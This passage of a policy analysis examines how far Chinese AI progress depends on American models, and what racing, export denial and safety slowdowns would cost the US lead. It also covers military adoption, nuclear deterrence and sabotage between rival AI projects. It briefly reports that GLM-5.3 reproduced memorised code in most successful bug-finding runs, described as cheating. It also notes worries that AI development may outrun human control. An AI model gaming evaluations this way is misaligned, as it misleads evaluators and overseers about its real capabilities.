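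Zhipu also knew what to aim for. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic tests this skill and how Mythos Preview combines small weaknesses into complete attacks. By late June, another Chinese company, 360 Technology, claimed to have built its own version of Mythos. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that Zhipu's founder, Jie Tang, expected an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year.

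The timing suggests that this knowledge may have helped. According to the jc-aiwiki notes, Epoch found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber skills. On that trend, models would have reached its level around November 2026, but Zhipu reached it in August. But Epoch's range is 3 to 13 months, so models on the earlier trend might have reached that level by July anyway.

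Memorised code may have raised some of GLM-5.3's scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular found code reproduced from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs it examined. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation probably distorts the scores more than it distorts the comparison with American models.

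Anthropic has an interest in stressing how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, but the result also weakens its argument that Chinese laboratories stay close to American ones by distilling their models and evading the chip controls. Similarly, the House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", but their main warning about cyber attack concerns a skill that Zhipu probably developed largely through its own training.

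Zhipu's case is good evidence that Chinese companies do not need the answers of any single American model. But Zhipu had several other American models to learn from, so the case cannot show how it would have done without any.

### What Chinese companies do and what they admit

Zhipu's training methods are evidence of independent ability. MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* lists three: IndexShare for handling long texts, SAO for reinforcement learning on long tasks, and Slime for large-scale training. Zhipu also says that its systems, working with Chinese security teams, found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. These findings could become training data that did not come from an American model. But at the launch Zhipu had publicly disclosed only 53 of the vulnerabilities, so outsiders could not check the total.

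Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with "world-class, innovative talent", plenty of data and cheap energy. This praise is more credible because Anthropic also attributes their success partly to copying, and so has little reason to flatter them. DeepSeek's R1 experiments with reinforcement learning also suggest that Chinese laboratories can make progress through their own research.

To support the opposite view, Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who fear that a shortage of computing power will leave them further behind. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These statements are good evidence that Chinese companies need American chips, but they don't show that they need American models.

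Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that calls distillation the "back door" Chinese laboratories depend on as a core part of their business model. This evidence is more relevant, and it is surprising from state media because Beijing officially promotes self-reliance. But Anthropic chose the quotation to support its case, and a journalist may not know what data a laboratory trained on or how well it could have managed without that data.

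According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories also use American models as research tools, for example to write and correct code. They would lose this help if American companies managed to close every account. But the best Chinese models now code well enough to replace much of this help, so the loss would probably be modest.

### Low, middle and high cases for pass-through

Pass-through is the share of an American speed-up or slowdown that carries over to China's progress. At a pass-through of 40%, for example, a slowdown that delayed American progress by six months would delay Chinese laboratories by 2.4 months. Nobody has measured pass-through, but two published claims suggest how large it might be.

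Saif Khan estimates that the gap between US and Chinese models, now about seven months, could almost double without distillation. If China fell those extra seven months behind over two years, distillation would account for about 30% of its pace of progress, or nearly 60% if it happened over one year. Anthropic claims that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed off both China's access to US models and the workarounds China uses to get chips. For that to happen, China would have to fall another 5 to 17 months behind in roughly two years, losing 20–70% of its pace. Losing US models alone would account for less than that, because Anthropic's claim includes chips.

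Both claims are about cutting off access to US models. Pass-through also includes what Chinese laboratories learn by watching American releases. That learning would continue after a cut-off but shrink if US development slowed. The three cases below account for both access and this learning, and they are judgments rather than measurements.

| Case | Pass-through | What would have to be true | Chinese progress lost if the US loses six months |
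|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | Distillation mainly saves money, and Chinese laboratories can soon replace it with their own training | 1.2 months |
| Middle | 40% | American outputs supply perhaps a quarter of the Chinese pace, and lessons from American releases supply the rest of the 40% | 2.4 months |
| High | 70% | Chinese laboratories struggle to produce training data for new skills until an American model has them | 4.2 months |

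The middle case fits the evidence best. The high case is hard to reconcile with GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results. The low case does not easily explain Khan's estimate or the gap between K3's general ability and its weakness at exploits. The low case seems more likely than the high one, because the evidence for the high case comes mostly from companies and officials who want restrictions.

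An American speed-up may also affect Chinese progress by a different amount than a slowdown would. If an American company made faster progress but kept its new models private, Chinese laboratories could learn only from news about them, as happened with Mythos Preview. They might also lack the chips to keep up, even with full access to the models. A slowdown would take time to affect them, because a laboratory seven months behind would still have seven months of existing American models to learn from.

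## What a US lead costs under different assumptions about dependence

American officials who want a longer military lead over China can try to speed up American AI, hold back Chinese AI, or get new models into their own forces sooner. Others want American companies to slow down for safety, and need to know how much of the lead that would use up. Most of these choices depend on pass-through, for which 20%, 40% and 70% are reasonable low, middle and high cases. Two simple relations illustrate how, though most of the numbers in them are assumptions.

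### From a capability gap to a military lead

Suppose an American company finishes a model with a new skill. US forces start to use it after their adoption delay. A Chinese laboratory reaches the same skill later, after the capability gap has passed, and the PLA then needs its own adoption delay. So:

military lead = capability gap + China's adoption delay − US adoption delay

If Chinese models gain a skill four months after US models, and the PLA then takes six months to field it while US forces take 12, the US lead is 4 + 6 − 12 = −2 months. The PLA would be using the skill two months before US forces, despite having weaker models.

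These delays probably make the PLA look faster than it is. For a command or intelligence aid, the delay is roughly 12 to 31 months for the PLA and 3 to 12 for the United States. With a gap of seven months, the American lead would be between 7 and 35 months. But the PLA might cut its delay to six months once its units have equipment that lets them swap models, and US forces might need 12 months for a new system or after another dispute with a supplier.

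Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models one to two years behind and tries to win by putting them into drones, robots and missile targeting sooner. The description rests mostly on private conversations. To offset that gap, the PLA would have to adopt new models one to two years faster than US forces, and so far it seems to be slower.

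Anthropic also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Its claim that a government can field a new capability within weeks therefore slightly weakens its own case. If both armies could move that quickly, their delays would nearly cancel out and the military lead would be no longer than the capability gap. If the PLA took one month and US forces took 12, then even with a seven-month capability gap, the PLA would field the capability four months earlier.

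Michael Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it, so the army with the best technology may not be the first to use it well. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, and few navies mastered them. An open-weight language model costs almost nothing to copy, but a headquarters that relies on one has to change who reads reports, who proposes targets and who checks the result. If Horowitz is right, the PLA's free access to DeepSeek's weights removes the financial obstacle but not the harder problem of reorganising.

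Several American proposals aim to shorten the US delay. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by The Decoder, CSET researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul call for the Pentagon to work more closely with frontier laboratories and to place engineers and data scientists in the field. They describe the usual pace of US procurement as "glacial" and think reforming procurement will not be enough. The think-tank FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how China brings a commercial technique into the PLA through a first contract, then spreads it through follow-on contracts and experiments with doctrine. It advises the United States to compete with this system without copying China's politics. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* states in its full title that "the fastest military" will win.

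*A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) proposes a different remedy. Dees, a retired US Army major general, argues that private companies have an effective veto over how the Pentagon uses their models, and that Washington should invest in open models that it and its closest allies control. Such a model would have spared the Pentagon the months it spent replacing Claude. But if it were weaker than the best closed models, US forces would lose some of the capability gap in exchange for a shorter adoption delay. They would benefit only if the delay shrank by more months than the gap did. If Washington published the weights, the PLA could also download them.

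### How pass-through changes the price of a lead

Let d be the pass-through, written as a fraction. If American developers reach a given level D months earlier than they otherwise would, Chinese developers reach it dD months earlier. The gap therefore grows by the difference:

change in gap = D − dD = (1 − d)D

To gain one month of lead, the US has to speed up by 1 ÷ (1 − d) months. If the US slows down, D is negative and the same formula gives the amount by which the gap shrinks. "Denial" in the table means keeping American model outputs from Chinese developers, and the third column shows the results if denial halves the pass-through.

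| Pass-through (d) | Months of US speed-up per month of lead | The same, if denial halves d | Lead lost in a six-month US slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 months |
| 0.2 (low case) | 1.25 | 1.1 | 4.8 months |
| 0.4 (middle case) | 1.7 | 1.25 | 3.6 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 3 months |
| 0.7 (high case) | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 months |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 months |

When dependence is high, racing adds little to the US lead, denial is valuable, and restraint gives up little. At a pass-through of 0.8, the United States has to advance five months to gain one month of lead, and blocking half the flow cuts this to 1.7 months. Low dependence reverses all three. At 0.2, most of each month of faster progress adds to the lead, denial has little left to block, and most of each month of slowdown is lost from the lead.

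Each month cut from the US military's delay in adopting AI adds a full month to its lead over China. None of that gain is lost to pass-through, because Chinese laboratories cannot learn how the Pentagon adopts AI from Claude's answers. In the middle case, American developers would have to speed up by 1.7 months for the same gain.

### What racing buys

President Trump has opposed calls to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks similarly claims that every month counts. A month of faster American progress adds about 24 days to the lead if the pass-through is 0.2, and six days if it is 0.8.

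Each further month of speed-up also takes more compute than the last. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, IFP thinks this should give them a lead of about 13 months. These figures imply that each month of progress takes about 24% more effective compute, since 1.24 to the power of 13 is about 16. The five months of speed-up needed to gain one month of lead at a pass-through of 0.8 would therefore take about 2.9 times as much.

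Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. If the extra computing power had to come from such spending alone, a 24% increase would add about $156 billion a year, and an increase to 2.9 times the current plans would add about $1.2 trillion. This calculation is crude because better methods supply part of effective compute and the companies use their data centres for much else. Even so, it suggests that the United States could not simply outspend a follower that copied most of its progress.

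### What denial buys

Anthropic makes the most ambitious claim for denial, that the US would have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington cut off China's access to both restricted chips and the outputs of US models. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

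The lower end of the range is believable on IFP's figures. IFP estimates that distillation removes about 6.5 of the 13 months of lead that American computing power should provide, so stopping it completely would restore the lead to about 13 months. The upper end is much harder to reach. Under the same conversion from computing power to months of lead, a 24-month lead would take about 167 times as much computing power as the Chinese laboratories have. Anthropic itself cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's computing power, or a lead of roughly 11 months.

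The result depends heavily on how one converts chips into months. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which turns Anthropic's elevenfold figure into 12 to 25 months, almost exactly the range Anthropic claims. IFP and Anthropic also make different comparisons, one between top laboratories and the other between whole countries. Anthropic also expects that extra computing power will help American laboratories find better methods, which would make the lead longer than a simple conversion suggests.

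Measures against distillation reduce pass-through by blocking model outputs, whereas chip controls slow China's own work. By IFP's figures, each halving of the Chinese laboratories' computing power would add about three months to the gap. Astral Codex Ten uses an earlier IFP projection to argue that wide sales of American chips would have cut the US advantage in 2026 from between 10 and 30 times China's computing power to about twice. If each tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, those sales would have shortened the US lead by 8 to 28 months, far more than any safety rule now under discussion would.

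The first reports on tighter denial came in late 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, and thought the new limits on rented chips could push the release to early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

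In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects measures against distillation to delay updates to existing models fairly soon, and limits on rented chips to affect mainly the next generation. Tom's Hardware gives an estimate that the gap could widen from 3–6 months to 9, still less than Anthropic's figure of 12.

These reports support the view that denial slows Chinese laboratories, but they rest largely on unnamed sources, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off. According to VOA, the US Commerce Department will consider requests case by case from data centres that already serve Chinese companies, so some supply may continue. Chinese developers are looking for substitutes. Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. In November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4,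 which is based on a smaller existing model, and claims that a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

A fall in harvested data does not reduce pass-through by the same proportion either. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI reports that testers' success at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk points out that when a customer uses Claude as a programming agent, many of its actions run on the customer's own computer, where a laboratory can still see them and train on them. The remaining 1–10% of the data may also be the most useful part, since a distiller that gets fewer answers will presumably ask for the skills it lacks.

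### Sceptics of denial

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI technology is "too diffuse and fast-moving to contain". If so, Washington could do little to keep American work from reaching China, even though Chinese progress might depend heavily on it. If denial blocked only a tenth of a pass-through of 0.8, the US would have to speed up by about 3.6 months to gain one month of lead, compared with 5 months without denial. Speeding up would still add little to the lead, and slowing down would still take little away from it. Someone who thinks that denial cannot work therefore has a reason to favour restraint if dependence is high.

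Other sceptics question whether AI is a race that one country can win. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the story that "whoever gets to something resembling AGI wins". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. If reaching it first doesn't settle the contest, a year's lead may bring a useful but temporary advantage, and the United States should give up less for it.

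Someone can support chip limits without great confidence that denying China technology will hold back its military. McFaul recommends the limits with Bresnick, but in remarks that CSET reproduces, he said the range of technologies in the procurement documents "speaks to our limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". These positions are compatible because chip limits can hold back DeepSeek's next model but can do much less about a torpedo's homing software.

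Denying one input can also increase reliance on another. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers use distillation partly to offset American chip curbs, because they can reuse the answer to an expensive query. Suppose chip controls slow China's own training but lead its laboratories to copy more, raising pass-through from 0.2 to 0.4. The gap may well grow, but the United States would then have to speed up its research by 1.7 months, rather than 1.25, to gain each extra month of lead. A government that restricts chips therefore has more reason to restrict model outputs as well.

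### What restraint costs

Much safety regulation would barely slow American companies. Astral Codex Ten estimates that current proposals, such as requirements to test models for dangerous abilities and report the results, would add about 1–2% to the cost of training. Using its rate for converting computing power into time, a 2% loss of computing power would set companies back three to six days, and a 10% loss would set them back two weeks to a month.

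Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used the time to make their models safer. He worries that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and that progress may outrun people's ability to control them. His second essay, discussed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), proposes principles for legislation that include a speed limit on this process.

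Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead would hold if pass-through (d) were zero. If China slows as well, a lead of L months allows a slowdown of L ÷ (1 − d) months before the Chinese laboratories catch up. In the middle case, a seven-month lead would last through nearly 12 months of slowdown, so a one-year slowdown would use it up. A seven-month lead would outlast a two-year slowdown only if pass-through were above about 0.7.

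Anthropic's claims about distillation are in tension with the worry that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. Amodei, its chief executive, called that argument "absolutely correct" in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. Anthropic now argues that Chinese laboratories stay close partly by harvesting the outputs of American models. The more they rely on this, the less ground America would lose to them by slowing down.

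The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, "pacing the capabilities of US models alone might be enough to slow progress globally", without a treaty. The essay labels this speculation and calls for measurements of how much of each foreign model derives from American ones. ChinaTalk argues in more detail that slowing down is "more compatible with sustaining the US lead than many people currently ...".

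ChinaTalk considers limits on the computing power that American laboratories may use. By IFP's figures, halving it would set them back about 3.3 months, because each further step in ability requires multiplying the computing power. In the middle case, the US lead would shrink by about two months. The loss would probably grow over time, since laboratories also use computing power to discover better methods.

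It also considers a rule requiring companies to test finished models for longer before releasing them. China would have fewer new models to learn from, while American research continued. If US forces could use the models during the wait, a six-month delay might lengthen the military lead by as much as 2.4 months in the middle case. But if a developer considers a model too risky to sell, it may also be too risky to use in a command post. If US forces waited as well, the lead would shrink by 3.6 months.

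Amodei would combine restraint with denial. In the 2025 interview he hoped export controls would give the United States a lead of perhaps two years, six months of which it could spend on safety. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make them more comfortable with a slowdown. But denial also lowers pass-through, so each month of slowdown reduces the US lead by more.

Suppose denial halves the pass-through from 0.4 to 0.2 and adds half of IFP's 6.5 months to a seven-month gap.

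| Lead remaining after | Without denial | With denial |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 7 months | 10.3 months |
| Six-month slowdown | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| One-year slowdown | About zero | 0.7 months |

Denial still helps, but its benefit falls from more than three months to less than one as the slowdown lengthens. Denial would also have to start well before the slowdown, because Chinese laboratories need time to fall behind.

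Qian doubts that Washington would ever consider its lead large enough, because people fear Chinese advantages that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot use it for AI without advanced chips and memory. Some prominent Chinese researchers have gone home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If Qian is right, China has few unused resources that would help it speed up while America slows down.

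The state-run *China Daily* described Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development as a move "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also argued that American efforts to block Chinese AI had failed, citing DeepSeek and Kimi K3. But if Chinese developers do not need American inputs, a slowdown in American frontier development would give them a chance to catch up, and Beijing should welcome it. The complaint makes more sense if the proposal can combine a slowdown with effective denial of those inputs.

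Some arguments for restraint do not depend on pass-through. An article in Lawfare argues that if the two countries were already level, they should race less because cooperation would serve them better.

### Where the two relations break down

Pass-through differs between skills. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories have drawn most on American work in programming by AI agents, where the actions are visible and tests can check the result. Kimi K3's failure to complete exploits suggests that less exploit-writing skill has passed through. If pass-through were 0.7 for programming and 0.2 for exploits, a six-month slowdown would reduce the US lead by 1.8 months in programming and 4.8 months in exploits. A government that relied on the average could therefore choose a policy that suits office software but not cyber attack. The two skills also overlap because an exploit is a program, so a laboratory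 can use its own training to turn copied programming skill towards attack.

Pass-through can also fall for opposite reasons. If American companies block access to their models' outputs and Chinese laboratories cannot replace them, China slows and the gap grows. If the laboratories build their own training data instead, pass-through falls just as far, but the gap stays the same or shrinks again. The second relation gives the same estimate of what the US must give up for a month of lead in both cases, although denial has worked only in the first.

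AI Under Heaven suggests that copying may hold China back. It compares Chinese AI with the Soviet chip industry, which copied American chips exactly and so stayed behind them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality. Denying Chinese laboratories access to US models could push them to make that change. The United States would then have a longer lead for a year or two but face a stronger rival afterwards. Chips would be slower to replace than training data. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire says that Huawei's chip plans through 2028 show that quality has stalled.

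The capability gap between frontier models hardly matters for many weapons, such as torpedoes and drone swarms. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, logistics and alliances also count. A longer lead in language models would not answer that question. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's account of the danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

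Copying a model also doesn't give China a finished weapon. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons are so complex that imitating them is far harder than it was a century ago. Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and organisations. Distilling a model is easier than copying a fighter, because a new model can learn some of the original's skill from its answers, and a computer can check many of those answers. But Gilli and Gilli's argument still applies when the PLA connects the copied model to radars, missiles and command posts, so pass-through is probably lower into weapons than into models.

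Both relations also give every month of lead the same value. If AI systems increasingly build their own successors, a seven-month lead could mean a much larger gap in ability in 2028 than in 2026. A leader that slowed down and lost only two months of its lead could then give up a large advantage in ability, while one that kept racing would have less time to find out whether its own systems were safe to use.

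## Dangers that a US lead itself can create

A US lead also creates risks because China reacts to it. If the Chinese government expects to fall further behind, it may build more nuclear weapons, put them on higher alert or try to sabotage American AI projects. Or it may avoid a war it expects to lose and seek an agreement. Its choice depends partly on how long it expects the gap to last, and therefore on how much Chinese AI relies on American inputs.

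### Chinese fears for the nuclear arsenal

On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Buckley also interviewed experts and former American officials. UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* ("Are China's 620 nuclear warheads at risk?"), a summary from Taiwan, reports that the researchers fear AI could help American forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles, and that China will be slower to apply the same techniques.

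To deter a nuclear attack, a country needs a second-strike force, meaning enough weapons that can survive the attack and hit back. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think-tank, describe how AI might weaken such a force. AI could pinpoint submarines and mobile launchers, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or improve missile defences enough to stop the few missiles that survived.

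Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, the change would come before the order to fire, in the information that reaches decision-makers. The scenario is hypothetical, and a land-based missile from the United States would still take about half an hour to reach China. A faster decision would matter more against a mobile launcher that left its hiding place briefly, if American forces had a weapon close enough to hit it. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said China fears a rapid attack on any weapon that emerges or starts to move.

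The studies are good evidence that China fears American military AI, but they don't reliably show what that AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that Buckley's article does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, and contains no official statement from Beijing. An older study by CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. It compared their worries to the Cold War fear of a "missile gap".

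Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even very good AI would struggle to spot a missile under a bridge or distinguish a submarine from ocean noise. An attacker would also have to destroy hundreds of targets almost simultaneously and without error. But Chinese planners have to prepare for what American AI might do in ten years, and they can make the same decisions even if their fears are exaggerated.

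### More warheads, faster alert and delegated launch

Suppose an American first strike would destroy 90% of China's warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620, so 62 would survive. If better AI raised the share destroyed to 95%, China would need 1,240 warheads for 62 to survive. The percentages are invented, but they show how a modest improvement in American targeting could lead China to double its arsenal.

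China could also plan to fire sooner. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. The missiles no longer have to survive the attack, but leaders have only minutes to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's former arms control envoy, told the Senate in December 2025 that China was moving to this policy, according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). He said it created "a hair trigger kind of environment". The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in its summary of Buckley's article, writes that PLA researchers see a choice between launch on warning and the risk of losing the whole arsenal. The other summaries leave this out, so it may be the newspaper's own interpretation.

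A leader who fears that an attack could kill him or cut his communications can also authorise commanders to fire without him. This makes retaliation more certain, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. Xi seems unlikely to delegate that power, since he distrusts his generals and has purged many of them. He might find automation more attractive, though two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information along the chain of command. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, in California, told The New York Times that nobody is handing the launch decision to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to make it.

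China's arsenal remains much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which each deploy about 1,800 warheads, according to Clubic. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 by 2030, an increase of roughly 95 a year. China has built some 320 silos in its northern deserts and tested a long-range missile from a submarine in July. Silos are easy to spot by satellite, but an attacker has to hit every one that might contain a missile.

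AI is unlikely to be the main reason for this growth. Xi began the expansion about ten years ago, when language models had little military use. According to Jamestown, Zhang Yan of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in 2018 that precise conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Billingslea thinks China wants at least parity with the United States and will match its number of deployed strategic weapons by 2035. To reach 1,800 by then, China would have to add about 160 warheads a year after 2030, well above the pace in the Pentagon's forecast. If parity is the aim, China would keep building even if American AI stopped improving.

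### The temptation to sabotage or strike early

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that major powers may soon deter one another from building AI that could upset the balance between them. Each power holds back because it knows a rival could disable its project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing this dynamic, not advocating attacks, and that careful management could prevent escalation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

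According to this argument, a large and visible US lead is dangerous. If Beijing believed that an American company was months away from a system that would give the United States a permanent advantage, it might see waiting as riskier than attacking.

History gives only limited support to the idea that a US lead could provoke a Chinese attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But Iran and North Korea were much weaker than their attackers, and the Allies were already at war with Germany. China would have to attack a stronger, nuclear-armed country in peacetime.

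*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only a missile attack could stop them, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Deterrence also works only if each side can see what the other is building. China can follow public releases, but an American company can keep its strongest model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Beijing might therefore miss a decisive project, or attack a harmless one because of a rumour.

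Winter-Levy and Lalwani question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate its rivals. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and nearly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to make either country do what it wants, largely because both have nuclear weapons. If China trusted its own arsenal to protect it, it could fall behind in AI without facing defeat and would have little reason to attack a data centre. The danger of a US lead therefore depends heavily on whether the lead threatens China's missiles. Beijing might have to choose between defeat and attack if AI helped the US track mobile launchers, but an American advantage in office software would hardly force that choice.

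### The case for a clear lead

A clear lead may instead make China more cautious, since a government is less likely to start a war it expects to lose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberspace, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead may also make talks easier. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the US lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with Beijing.

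A wide gap could also reduce the pressure to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

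A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win only if it chooses a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will not try to overtake as long as:

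s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ ÷ e, up to the maximum of 1. The numbers below are illustrative and use the model's own scale, which does not convert into months.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

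Close races are the most dangerous, and hostility makes them worse. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually adds to the danger too. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A leader that can see a rival just behind it drops precautions it would otherwise keep. But when enmity is low and risk-taking brings a large advantage, teams that know everybody's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

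This result conflicts with the argument about sabotage, which depends on each side seeing the other's progress. The two differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot attack one another. Better information about Chinese models might prevent a mistaken attack but also lead an American company to test its next model less.

The model supports a clear lead only under the strong assumptions that the first success ends the contest and that a leader with time to spare will spend it on safety. Trump opposes slowing down. So does Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, who said in Hong Kong that fears should not restrict AI development, according to the Russian news site sia.ru.

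The leading AI company's closest rival is usually another American company. If OpenAI and Anthropic are close together, a wider gap with Zhipu does little to relieve the competitive pressure on either. A longer US lead would make them safer only if something else, such as a law or an agreement binding both, eased the race between them.

### How dependence changes the incentives

If Chinese laboratories can reproduce American advances within months, Beijing has little reason to attempt sabotage or other desperate measures, because it can wait. An attack would also damage the American projects that Chinese companies learn from.

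A US lead gives both militaries a reason to hurry. US forces may need 3 to 12 months to bring a new model into use, so a seven-month lead could end before they have benefited from it. Commanders may therefore shorten testing, and the PLA could do the same to save time. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, copying reduces the leader's margin over its rival, which leaves the leader less room for precautions.

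Denying China access should make the US lead last longer, perhaps 13 months instead of seven if it stopped distillation completely, which would leave more time for testing. But Chinese leaders would see a gap that Washington had chosen to create and could widen again, and they might read it as coercion. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the US Commerce Department's rules of 16 November on rented chips.

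China's reaction so far looks more like part of a trade dispute than preparation for war. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to expire later in November. Yet two days after the rules came out, Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport in Shenzhen. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls. This is some evidence that China won't act desperately, but the rules had only just taken effect, and a two-year US lead might produce a different reaction.

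If China's progress is mostly independent of US models, the United States has to extend its lead mainly through faster research. China could see that as ordinary competition and hope to catch up through its own work. But the United States would have fewer ways to stay ahead without racing, so the pressure to cut corners would return.

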